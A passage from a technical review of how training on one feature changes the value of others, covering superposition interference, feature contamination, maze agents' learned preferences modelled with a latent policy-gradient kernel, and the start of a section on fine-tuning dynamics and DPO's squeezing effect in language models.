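Chance can largely determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the overlaps between classes across ten small networks in each of several settings. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the overlaps in one network had a correlation of only about 0.18 with those in another. When all the inputs were correlated, the figure was between 0.80 and 0.92, so the data largely determined which classes overlapped. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that overlap can be useful when features are correlated.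 Networks gave similar directions to features that often occur together, so each helped to reconstruct the other, especially when neurons were scarce or training used weight decay.

A cosine therefore says little about how much two features actually interact. In September 2026, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed a measure that they call effective interference:

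I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, π is the fraction of inputs in which both features are active, and M is the average product of their strengths in those inputs. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 that is active together in 0.1% of inputs, with M = 4, has an effective interference of 0.0012. A pair with a cosine of 0.1 that is active together in 20% of inputs, with M = 1, has an effective interference of 0.02, about 17 times as much.

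Costa and Tolooshams measured this in sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the most constrained autoencoders, the overall overlap between directions rose during training, while effective interference peaked and then fell. Training separated the features that were often active together and left others overlapping. Less constrained autoencoders kept much more positive interference. Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns with MNIST images.

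Effective interference concerns how features combine when an autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity, which is different from spillover during learning. If A and B never occur together, their effective interference is zero, but in the example with a cosine of 0.3, training on A alone changed B's value. The autoencoder results suggest that features that rarely occur together may keep the largest overlaps, so later training on one could affect the other. Costa and Tolooshams did not test this.

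### Feature contamination

Features can also interfere when their directions in the input are at right angles. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed a two-layer ReLU network that learns to separate two classes. Core features determine the label, while background features have the same distribution in both classes and so offer no shortcut for predicting it.

Early in training, many neurons become active almost only for one class. A ReLU neuron that is inactive for an example receives no update from it. For an active neuron that favours the positive class, positive examples increase its weight on each background feature they contain, and negative examples decrease it. If the neuron responded equally to both classes, these updates would cancel. Suppose instead that it is active for 95 per cent of positive examples and 5 per cent of negative ones, and that a background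 feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both. The average update is then proportional to

½ × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.225

so the neuron's weight on the background grows along with its weights on the core features. In a linear network, every unit responds to every example and the average update is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network does not pick up the background. The effect is closer to spillover than to competition, because the background never reduces the error. It gains weight because it shares a neuron with a core feature.

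This does no harm while the background stays the same. In the theoretical model, the background features in the new inputs have negative strengths, which lower the neuron's total input. The neuron then responds less or not at all, which also reduces or removes the contribution of the core features. The network's loss approaches zero on familiar data but stays high on the new inputs, even with weight decay.

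For evidence from larger networks, Zhang and colleagues trained image models to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model that copes well with unfamiliar kinds of images. The copies did about as well as the originals on images like those in training. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half the gap between ordinary classifiers and the originals, and they did worse on two other datasets. The researchers argue that shortcuts cannot explain this difference, because the copies learned from the same representations that worked well for the originals. But a copy that matches the original on its training images can differ from it on other images for many reasons, so this experiment does not show that contamination is the cause.

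A more direct test added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures of the features that a ResNet learned from these images had visibly different colours from pictures of those it learned from the originals. This shows that an irrelevant feature can affect what a deep network learns, but not how much it changes the network's answers. The result is compatible with Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that training made irrelevant features harder to decode, because a neuron can respond to a background colour too weakly or inconsistently for a classifier to decode it reliably.

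## Maze agents: what training on one object does to preferences for others

Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object in a maze, then measured how strongly the agents pursued other objects. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The objects differed only in colour and shape, which makes it easier to trace an effect to a single feature than it is with photographs.

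### One goal in training, two objects in the tests

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid with black walls in about a fifth of its cells. At every step, a convolutional network receives an image of the whole maze and moves the agent up, down, left or right. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. An episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps.

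Each goal was red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black goals for another 3 million steps. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel of the image and so should give the same results. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Training for another 190 agents included distractors, which are visible objects that earn no reward, bringing the total to 298. The findings about individual features below come from the 108 agents trained without distractors.

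The tests added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 maze episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it ran out of time.

### Elo scores and coherent preferences

Training did not guarantee that these choices would follow any pattern. An agent trained without distractors had seen only one object at a time, so its reward did not depend on what it would do with two. It could have wandered aimlessly, or its preferences could have been circular, with cross over ring, ring over plus and plus over cross.

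To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1/(1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A timeout counts as a third competitor, with its score fixed at 0. Suppose an agent reaches a cross first in 60 episodes, reaches a ring first in 20 and times out in 20. When two outcomes are compared and the third is ignored, the cross beats both the ring and the timeout 75 per cent of the time, and the ring and the timeout tie. The cross therefore scores 191 and the ring 0. A negative score means the agent times out more often than it reaches that object first.

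The scores also constrain choices between other pairs. If a plus beats the cross 75 per cent of the time, it must beat the ring 90 per cent of the time. Circular preferences would break this rule, so no set of scores could describe them well.

The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding those in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 points on average. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly coherent, even in mazes unlike any they had trained in.

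The researchers estimated the value of a feature by averaging the scores of all objects that had it. Every colour appears with every shape in the tests, so a strong preference for crosses raises the averages for all four colours equally.

### Shape usually counts for more than colour

After a single stage of training, agents generally pursued the shape of their goal more than its colour, as the red-cross agent from the start of the report did. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Each feature's score, averaged over the agents whose goal had that feature, was highest for cross and lowest for black.

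This looks like overshadowing, but the single-stage results do not prove that the two features competed. The agent would show the same preference if it learned red and cross independently at different speeds, and training stopped before the slower one caught up. Separating these explanations would require agents trained on crosses of many colours or red objects of many shapes, but each goal here had one colour and one shape.

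Black may have scored lowest more because it predicts reward poorly than because it has a slow learning rate. The walls are black too, so an agent sees black throughout every maze in places that bring no reward, much like the unrewarded red objects in the earlier linear example. Agents with black goals generalised by shape rather than by colour.

### Training also changes the value of absent features

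Brown and Young next compared how single-stage agents valued features that were not in their goals. An agent valued such a feature more or less than agents did on average, depending on its goal. The researchers call this feature confusion.

Spillover is the most likely cause, because a feature absent from the goal object cannot compete for the error on that object. The comparison is limited because a feature can score below average without losing value during training, if its value rose less than in other agents. Each average also covers few agents, since only three single-stage agents trained on each shape and four on each colour.

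### What remains after a second goal

An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue and diamonds, as well as crosses. It valued blue and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. To measure how much an initial blue cross raised the value of blue, for instance, the researchers compared agents that started with a blue cross to agents that started with a red or black cross and had the same second goal. Features that appeared only in the first goal ended with much higher scores than in the matched agents, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

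Persistence is mostly a lack of interference, so it does not fit neatly under either competition or spillover. A feature missing from the second goal does not share that goal's error, and spillover from the second stage was evidently too weak to erase the feature's value. The agent also never encountered a blue diamond in the second stage, so that stage gave it no reason to stop pursuing them.

Persistence may also help explain why agents trained on more distinct features pursued more of the test objects. Most objects had negative average scores, but these were less negative after longer and more varied training.

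### Repeated features grow and hold back new ones

The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent's value for red increased instead.

Blocking predicts this result. The agent already pursues red objects at the start of the second stage, so it can reach the red cross without learning about its shape. The agents learned with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scales its updates by how much better or worse an outcome is than predicted. If the agent already reaches the goal reliably and predicts that it will, the updates are small and it learns little about the cross.

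The one-layer learning rule shows how far competition alone can explain the results. The table uses the earlier illustrative rates of 0.3 for cross and 0.1 for red, with 0.05 for diamond. Each stage continues until the goal object's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
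| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the third row, red starts the second stage at 0.67, leaving an error of 0.33. Cross gains three quarters of that and ends at 0.25, a third of what it gains without the earlier stage. Red ends at three times its value after training on the red cross alone.

The maze agents followed this pattern as a group. A feature shared by both goals ended with a higher value than if it had appeared only in the second goal. The second goal's other feature ended with a much lower value than when the goals shared no features.

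Neural networks can lose plasticity, becoming less able to learn anything new as training continues. The second comparison also helps rule this out as the reason for the extra inhibition when goals overlap. A general loss of plasticity should slow the learning of a new feature whether or not the goals overlap, and the agents in this comparison had all been through a first stage of equal length. Competition explains the extra inhibition better, although Brown and Young consider their findings consistent with both plasticity loss and gradient starvation.

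The training curves are consistent with this. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed, then quickly recovered. In some cases they did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

### When order matters

The last two rows of the table contain the same two goals in opposite orders, but cross ends at 0.25 in one and 0.75 in the other. Cross gains more when its goal comes first because red has not yet reduced the error. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, the linear rule would give the same final values in either order, since they share no features and training on one would not change the error on the other.

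Brown and Young compared pairs of agents trained on the same goals in opposite orders. When the goals shared a feature, reversing the order could greatly change the final values, and the final value for cross was often much lower if it came second. When the goals had no feature in common, they found no strong order effects. Spillover could produce order effects even without a shared feature, so it probably contributed little here.

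### Shape against colour, and shape against texture

The preference for shape seems to contradict a well-known finding about image classifiers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, a standard ResNet-50 classifier chose the texture 77.9 per cent of the time, whereas people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time.

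However, the two findings concern different choices. The maze objects differ in shape and colour, not texture. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an ImageNet classifier matched objects by shape or colour. The classifier matched them by shape in 68 per cent of tests with one set of images and 97 per cent with another. A network can therefore favour texture over shape and shape over colour.

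In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained networks to identify either a large letter or the small letters that formed it. The networks learned the large shape at least as accurately as the small "texture". The researchers traced much of the texture preference in ImageNet classifiers to the training images and to random cropping, a common practice that can cut off an object's outline. With larger crops, altered colours, blur, noise and longer training, the share of shape choices rose from 19.5 to 62.2 per cent.

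Shape may be more available in the mazes than in photographs. The maze agents always saw the whole object, which was at most 16 pixels wide. Units in the second layer of their network receive input from an area 20 pixels wide, so they can respond to a complete cross. An object that fills a photograph is much larger, and a network needs more layers before its units can respond to the whole outline.

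Researchers also disagree about the texture preference itself. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) found in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* that trained networks preferred shape when tested more like children are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the combined images are hard to recognise, and that a shape-to-texture ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

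Another approach is to remove a feature and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut images into small squares and shuffled them. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two changes may not remove equal amounts of useful information. They compared blurring with warping at levels that made the image categories similarly hard to separate, and all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. The maze tests measure which feature an agent prefers when features conflict, which Jiang, Luo and colleagues distinguish from relying on a feature to recognise ordinary images.

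Evidence that convolutional networks generally favour shape over colour is weaker than it first appears. Brown and Young cite *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018), which reports a shape preference, but those networks had learned categories defined by shape. Before training, a convolutional network matched objects by colour 42 per cent of the time and by shape 38 per cent. Networks trained on categories defined by colour came to prefer colour, and needed less data to do so. Training also favoured colour over shape in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

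### One random seed per agent

Other maze agents have preferred colour to shape. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they usually went to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced this result in simpler mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate it. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can find a yellow line through either one. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. The apparent choice between colour and shape depended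 partly on which colour channel an agent had happened to use.

The random seed can affect image classifiers too. Ritter and colleagues found that shape preference varied greatly in strength between networks with the same architecture and nearly equal accuracy.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this, which is reasonable for findings averaged over many two-stage agents, since 40 of the 96 had goals that shared exactly one feature and 48 had goals that shared none. The argument is weaker for the comparisons between individual agents and for feature confusion, where each average covers only three or four agents. All the agents used the same architecture, learning algorithm and type of maze, so the ranking of features could change if any of these did.

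## Maze agents: a model that recovers feature learning rates and similarities

Comparing maze agents shows that some features gain value faster than others and that training on one feature can change the value of another. These comparisons don't measure the size of either effect, because every goal combined a colour with a shape. Brown and Young estimated both sizes with a small model that simulates an agent's training, a method they call latent policy gradients. The model predicts which objects an agent will pursue after training, given the list of objects the agent trained with.

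### From features to choices

The model describes an object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. The simulated agent has ten adjustable numbers of its own, w, called latents because they have no direct counterpart in the maze or the real network. An object's value is

V(φ) = φ · Sw

The saliency matrix S is ten-by-ten, the same for every agent, and fixed during the simulated training. A feature's value is the inner product of its row in S with w. The value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross. If the rows for two features overlap, a change in w that raises one feature's value also changes the other's.

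The softmax function turns values into choices. When objects A and B are both in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is

e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for running out of time, whose value is fixed at 0. This is the Elo model in different units, where one unit of value equals about 174 Elo points.

### Simulated training

With only the goal in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability Π = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the goal's value. Training changes w to increase

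J = Π + τh(Π), where h(Π) = −Π ln Π − (1 − Π) ln(1 − Π)

The first term is the chance of success. The second, weighted by τ, rewards some randomness, because the entropy h is highest when success and failure are equally likely. Without the second term, v would grow forever, as values do under cross-entropy.

The direction in which w moves follows from the chain rule, which multiplies three derivatives:

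dJ/dΠ = 1 + τ ln((1 − Π)/Π) = 1 − τv

dΠ/dv = Π(1 − Π)

dv/dw = Sᵀφ

Each step therefore changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) Π(1 − Π) Sᵀφ

The factor 1 − τv corresponds to the error in the one-layer rule. It shrinks as the goal's value v rises and reaches zero at v = 1/τ, where training ends. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so training ends at v ≈ 1.43, where the simulated agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time.

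A distractor changes the direction of the update. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red ring. If Π_d is the probability of going to the distractor and Π_0 the probability of timing out, w moves in proportion to

Π_0 × (row for red) + (Π_0 + Π_d) × (row for cross) − Π_d × (row for ring)

When all three outcomes are equally likely, cross gets twice the weight of red, and ring gets a negative weight. Red gets less weight than cross because it does not distinguish the goal from the distractor.

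### Each stage is a projection

Without a distractor, every update in a stage points along the same line, Sᵀφ, and training stops when φ · Sw = 1/τ. The points w that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in ten dimensions, and Sᵀφ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore projects w onto the hyperplane, which means that it moves w to the nearest point there. A stage that starts at w₀ ends at

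w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The second stage projects w onto the second goal's hyperplane. This changes w only along the hyperplane's normal, so values from the first stage can persist in the directions orthogonal to it.

The same geometry appears in work on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that if some set of weights solves all the tasks, training a linear model to convergence on one task after another is a series of projections. When each task has a single example, the update has the same form as the one above. This update is also the Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of equations by satisfying one equation at a time.

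How much the model forgets depends on the angle between the tasks. Evron and colleagues found that after training once on each of two tasks, the model forgets nothing if the angle is 0 or 90 degrees and forgets the most at intermediate angles. If the tasks alternate many times, the most forgetting occurs at smaller angles, because each projection between nearly parallel hyperplanes makes little progress.

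### Learning rates and similarities in one matrix

If w changes by c times Sᵀφ, the values of the ten features change by c times SSᵀφ, so the matrix SSᵀ determines how a training step on any object changes each feature's value. Its diagonal entries are the feature-specific learning rates, and its off-diagonal entries are the spillover between pairs of features. SSᵀ is the tangent kernel of the ten-number model, not of the agents' real networks.

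Brown and Young fitted S to the agents' behaviour. They simulated each agent's training, compared the predicted choices with the real ones, and used gradient descent to adjust S, τ and the starting value of the latents. The data consisted of about 82,000 combinations of an agent and a pair of test objects. Since rotating the latent space leaves SSᵀ unchanged, they required all entries of S below the diagonal to be zero. That left 57 fitted numbers in total, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent's network.

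The table shows part of the fitted SSᵀ.

| | Black | Red | Cross | Diamond | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.585 | 0.485 | −0.300 | 0.828 | 0.389 |
| Red | 0.485 | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| Cross | −0.300 | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.456 |
| Diamond | 0.828 | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 | −1.178 |
| Ring | 0.389 | 0.449 | −1.456 | −1.178 | 6.141 |

Cross has the highest learning rate, nearly twice that of red, and black has the lowest of any feature that appeared in a training goal. On a red cross, the value of cross grows in proportion to 8.882 − 0.414 = 8.468, and the value of red in proportion to 4.516 − 0.414 = 4.102. Ring is absent from the object, but its value changes in proportion to 0.449 − 1.456 = −1.007, so it falls.

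Features compete through the factor 1 − τv, which is the same for all of them. Once the cross feature has raised the value of the goal, the red feature can gain less.

### Red diamonds and red crosses again

These entries are enough to work through the training sequences that showed inhibition and strengthening. Suppose that all latents start at 0 and that each stage continues to its end point of 1.433. For a red cross, the learning rate of the whole object is

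φ · SSᵀφ = 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570

Cross ends at 1.433 × 8.468/12.570 ≈ 0.97 and red at 1.433 × 4.102/12.570 ≈ 0.47.

If a red diamond comes first, red reaches 0.80, diamond 0.63 and cross −0.20. A red cross is then worth 0.60, so the second stage adds only 0.83. Cross gains 0.56 and ends at 0.36, while red gains 0.27 and ends at 1.07. The first stage cuts the final value of cross by more than half and more than doubles that of red.

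| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Both goals together | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Competition accounts for most of the inhibition. Spillover adds to it, because the first stage pushes cross below zero.

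Reversing the order raises cross from 0.36 to 0.82. The order matters much less when a blue diamond replaces the red one, with cross ending at 0.93 if its goal comes second and 0.80 if it comes first. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when goals shared a feature. In the latent space, the direction for a red cross is about 70 degrees from the direction for a red diamond, but about 96 degrees from the one for a blue diamond, which is close to a right angle. The blue diamond's value falls only from 1.43 to 1.30 during the second stage.

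The value of a red diamond instead rises to 1.67 when a red cross follows it. Evron and colleagues' measure counts this as forgetting because the value has moved away from its target, even though the agent now pursues red diamonds more. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) describes a broader form of the theory, in which a task's solutions can fill a region instead of a flat surface. If any value of at least 1.43 counted as a solution, the rise would not count as forgetting.

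If training kept alternating between the red diamond and the red cross, each further round would remove about 88 per cent of the remaining distance to the values in the last row of the table. Those values are the same whichever goal comes first, so the model predicts that order effects fade when stages repeat. Brown and Young did not test this, since no agent was trained for more than two stages.

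### The starting point matters too

The fitted model starts every latent at −0.372 instead of 0, and it takes 100 steps in each stage instead of continuing exactly to the end point. The start is negative because untrained agents do not pursue goals. The rows of S have different sums, so the features start at different values, with red at −1.11 and cross at −0.27.

From this start, training to the end point on a red cross gives 1.63 for cross and −0.19 for red. With a red diamond first, the values are 0.28 for cross and 1.15 for red. Inhibition and strengthening both still occur and are larger than before.

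The start also changes the predicted choices. Suppose an agent trained on a red cross meets a blue cross and a red ring.

| Starting value of the latents | Blue cross | Red ring | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| −0.372 | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The simulated preference for the cross therefore comes partly from the starting values and not only from the learning rates in SSᵀ.

The model is less successful with the agent trained only on a red diamond. That agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, but from the fitted start, the model predicts almost equal average values for the two, about 0.32 each. This is one agent with one random seed, so the error may be only weak evidence about the matrix as a whole.

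### Comparing the model with simpler ones

Brown and Young scored predictions by their KL divergence from the real choices. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the predicted and observed probabilities match. They compared the full model with four alternatives and with random guessing, which assigns a probability of one third to each object and to a timeout. The last two columns show how well a model fitted only to one kind of agent predicted another kind.

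| Model | Fitted to all agents | Held-out agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.1534 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Feature pairs added, no off-diagonal entries | 0.1605 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| No off-diagonal entries | 0.1765 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
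| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Random guessing | 0.3679 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

Fitting feature values directly to each agent's own choices, without simulating its training, gave 0.1247, the best score possible for any model that adds up feature values. The full model achieves 89 per cent of the improvement from random guessing to that limit. The last stage alone achieves 67 per cent, so the earlier stage matters.

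The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.71 per cent of cases, excluding near-ties. With timeouts excluded and the remaining probabilities rescaled, it was correct in 79.03 per cent of cases.

Removing the off-diagonal entries made predictions noticeably worse, including on held-out agents, so their benefit does not come only from fitting more numbers to the same data. This result is good evidence that training on one feature affects others, but it probably overstates the size of the effect, because the off-diagonal entries also let each feature have its own starting value. Without them, the feature with the highest learning rate, which would be cross, must start with the lowest value. Brown and Young did not test a version with separate starting values and no spillover between features.

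Ignoring order made the fit worse by only 0.0021 when the researchers fitted the model to all agents, although order can change the value of cross by a factor of two in the worked example. Many agents had just one stage, and among the two-stage agents without distractors, order matters much only for the 40 whose goals shared exactly one feature. Fitting can also adjust S to compensate for some of the error from ignoring order.

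The transfer test prevents that adjustment. Brown and Young fitted S to one-stage agents, where order cannot matter, and then predicted the two-stage agents. Ignoring order made these predictions worse by 0.0167, about eight times as much as before. This is better evidence that the projections describe something real about sequential training. Even so, the predictions were worse than when the fit included two-stage agents.

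Transfer to agents with distractors worked better, with a score of 0.1535, nearly the same as for held-out agents in general. The update has two directions when a distractor is present, so the projection result is exact only for the 108 agents without one.

### Reading the fitted matrix

The entries of SSᵀ describe behaviour, and some are less certain than they look. Every object has exactly one colour and one shape, so if we add the same vector to every colour's row of S and subtract it from every shape's row, each object's latent direction stays the same. Every prediction also stays the same, but the entries of SSᵀ change. Choices between these objects therefore cannot fully determine how much of a red cross's learning rate belongs to red and how much to cross. Requiring zeros below the diagonal of S narrows the possibilities, but this constraint is only a mathematical convenience.

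Measuring each colour against the average colour, and each shape against the average shape, removes this ambiguity. The learning rates become 8.1 for cross, 3.5 for red, 2.9 for diamond and 0.8 for black, so their ranking is unchanged. The entry between cross and ring is still negative, but this is less informative because each shape's entries with all six shapes must now add up to zero, so a shape with a positive learning rate must have some negative entries with other shapes.

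No agent trained on a green object, a circle or a hollow diamond, so the matrix's learning rates for these features are by-products of the fit. Black's low rate may reflect the black walls, because the model receives only the features of objects and any effect of the walls therefore ends up in S.

The matrix is also an average over all 298 agents and the whole of training. In image classifiers, tangent kernels measured from gradients change most in the first few passes through the data, and they vary with the random batches. The kernels of the maze networks may do the same. Brown and Young could check by computing the gradients of their agents' choices at several points in training and comparing the resulting similarities with SSᵀ. If the two disagreed, the model could still predict choices, but the entries of the matrix would not be the network's learning rates.

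*Understanding and controlling a maze solving policy* describes a maze network that contains several redundant representations of its goal, spread over many units. Researchers could send the agent elsewhere by altering these representations. A network could similarly represent red in several places and still behave as though red had one value.

### Separate features or whole objects?

The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Dropping this assumption and giving each object its own score for each agent improved the best possible KL divergence from 0.1247 to 0.0921.

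It has some theoretical support. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied models with a fixed kernel in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For two-part inputs, they proved that the output for an unseen combination is the sum of one value for each part. The output for a combination seen in training can also include a value specific to that combination. They found that such sums also predicted the outputs of convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on suitable image tasks.

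The extra value can make a model underestimate new combinations. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, a model learned to add the values of two parts, but its answers for new pairs were a third too small because it had attached some of what it learned to the training pairs. They call this a memorisation leak and found a similar shrinkage in the image networks. A maze agent with the same tendency would value its training goal more than the sum of that goal's feature values, and other objects less than the sum of theirs.

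Their theorem does not strictly cover the maze agents, because the fitted similarities depend on which feature two objects share. If it did, addition would fail only for the training goals, which appear in 8 per cent of test pairs for an agent with one goal and 16 per cent for an agent with two. Brown and Young do not report whether the errors are concentrated in those pairs.

Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about how animals learn. In elemental theories, such as the Rescorla–Wagner model, each cue has its own value. In configural theories, the animal learns one value for the whole pattern of cues and responds to other patterns according to their similarity to it. *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* shows how to calculate the final values in both kinds of model without simulating the learning, much as the projection formula does for the maze model.

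In John Pearce's configural theory, the similarity of two patterns is the fraction of the first pattern's features that they share, multiplied by the fraction of the second pattern's features that they share. A red diamond and a red cross have a similarity of ½ × ½ = ¼. If training brings the red diamond to a value of 1, the red cross starts at 0.25 and has to gain only 0.75 to reach 1. After it does, a blue cross has a value of 0.19 and a red ring has a value of 0.44. Both would be 0.25 after training on the red cross alone.

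Configural theory therefore also predicts that the first goal holds back cross and strengthens red. These two findings support a shared error, but they do not show that the agents have separate values for colour and shape.

A different training task, which rewards red crosses and blue rings but not red rings or blue crosses, would distinguish the theories. If feature values add, the two rewarded objects have the same total value as the two unrewarded ones, because each pair contains one red, one blue, one cross and one ring. The agent therefore could not prefer both rewarded objects to both unrewarded ones. *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* reports that even insects can solve some problems of this type with combinations of smells.

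Elemental theories can handle such problems by adding an extra cue for each combination. The feature-pair alternative does this for the maze agents. Of its 45 pairs, only the 24 that join a colour to a shape can occur, one for each object. This alternative predicted choices better than the version with no off-diagonal entries but worse than the full model. Brown and Young did not combine feature pairs with spillover, so it is unclear how much pairs would add to the full model.

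Whether an agent learns values for separate features or for whole objects may depend on how long it has trained. For the maze objects, it would need only 10 values to cover the features but 24 to cover the whole objects, and the gap widens quickly with more kinds of feature. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* describes an experiment by Farashahi and colleagues in which people first learned the values of features and later switched to whole objects. If maze agents changed in the same way, summing feature values would predict their choices less accurately after longer training.

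## Fine-tuned language models: how training on one behaviour changes others

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) much as the maze model picks objects, but from many more options. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples to teach it particular behaviours. Each fine-tuning step also changes the probabilities of answers that are not in the examples.

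### One training step in three factors

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for these changes. Suppose the model takes a small training step on prompt u. The log-probabilities of the possible answers to another prompt, o, then change by approximately

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

Here η is the step size. G is the error on the training prompt, which in ordinary fine-tuning is the model's probabilities minus the target (1 for the training answer and 0 for every other answer). K is the tangent kernel, which converts the error at u into changes in the scores at o. It is now a matrix because each answer has its own score. A depends only on the model's current probabilities for o. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by those probabilities, from each answer's change, so an answer becomes more likely only if its score rises by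 more than the average.

When an answer has several tokens, the effects of the training tokens add up. The kernel then depends on the answers as well as the prompts, so the formula also describes how learning one answer to a question affects other answers to the same question.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Some training methods also lower the probability of bad answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland showed that lowering the rejected answer's probability can have an unwanted result, which they call the squeezing effect.

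Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training pushes C down, only the last layer changes, and the step size and kernel multiply to 1. Each answer's score changes by its probability minus its target, which is 1 for C and 0 for A and B. The changes are therefore +0.70 for A, +0.25 for B and −0.95 for C, and their probability-weighted average is 0.505. B's score rises by less than this average, so B becomes less likely although training targeted only C.

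| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| After one step against C | 0.806 | 0.183 | 0.011 |
| After two steps against C | 0.889 | 0.109 | 0.002 |
| After one step against A instead | 0.581 | 0.360 | 0.059 |

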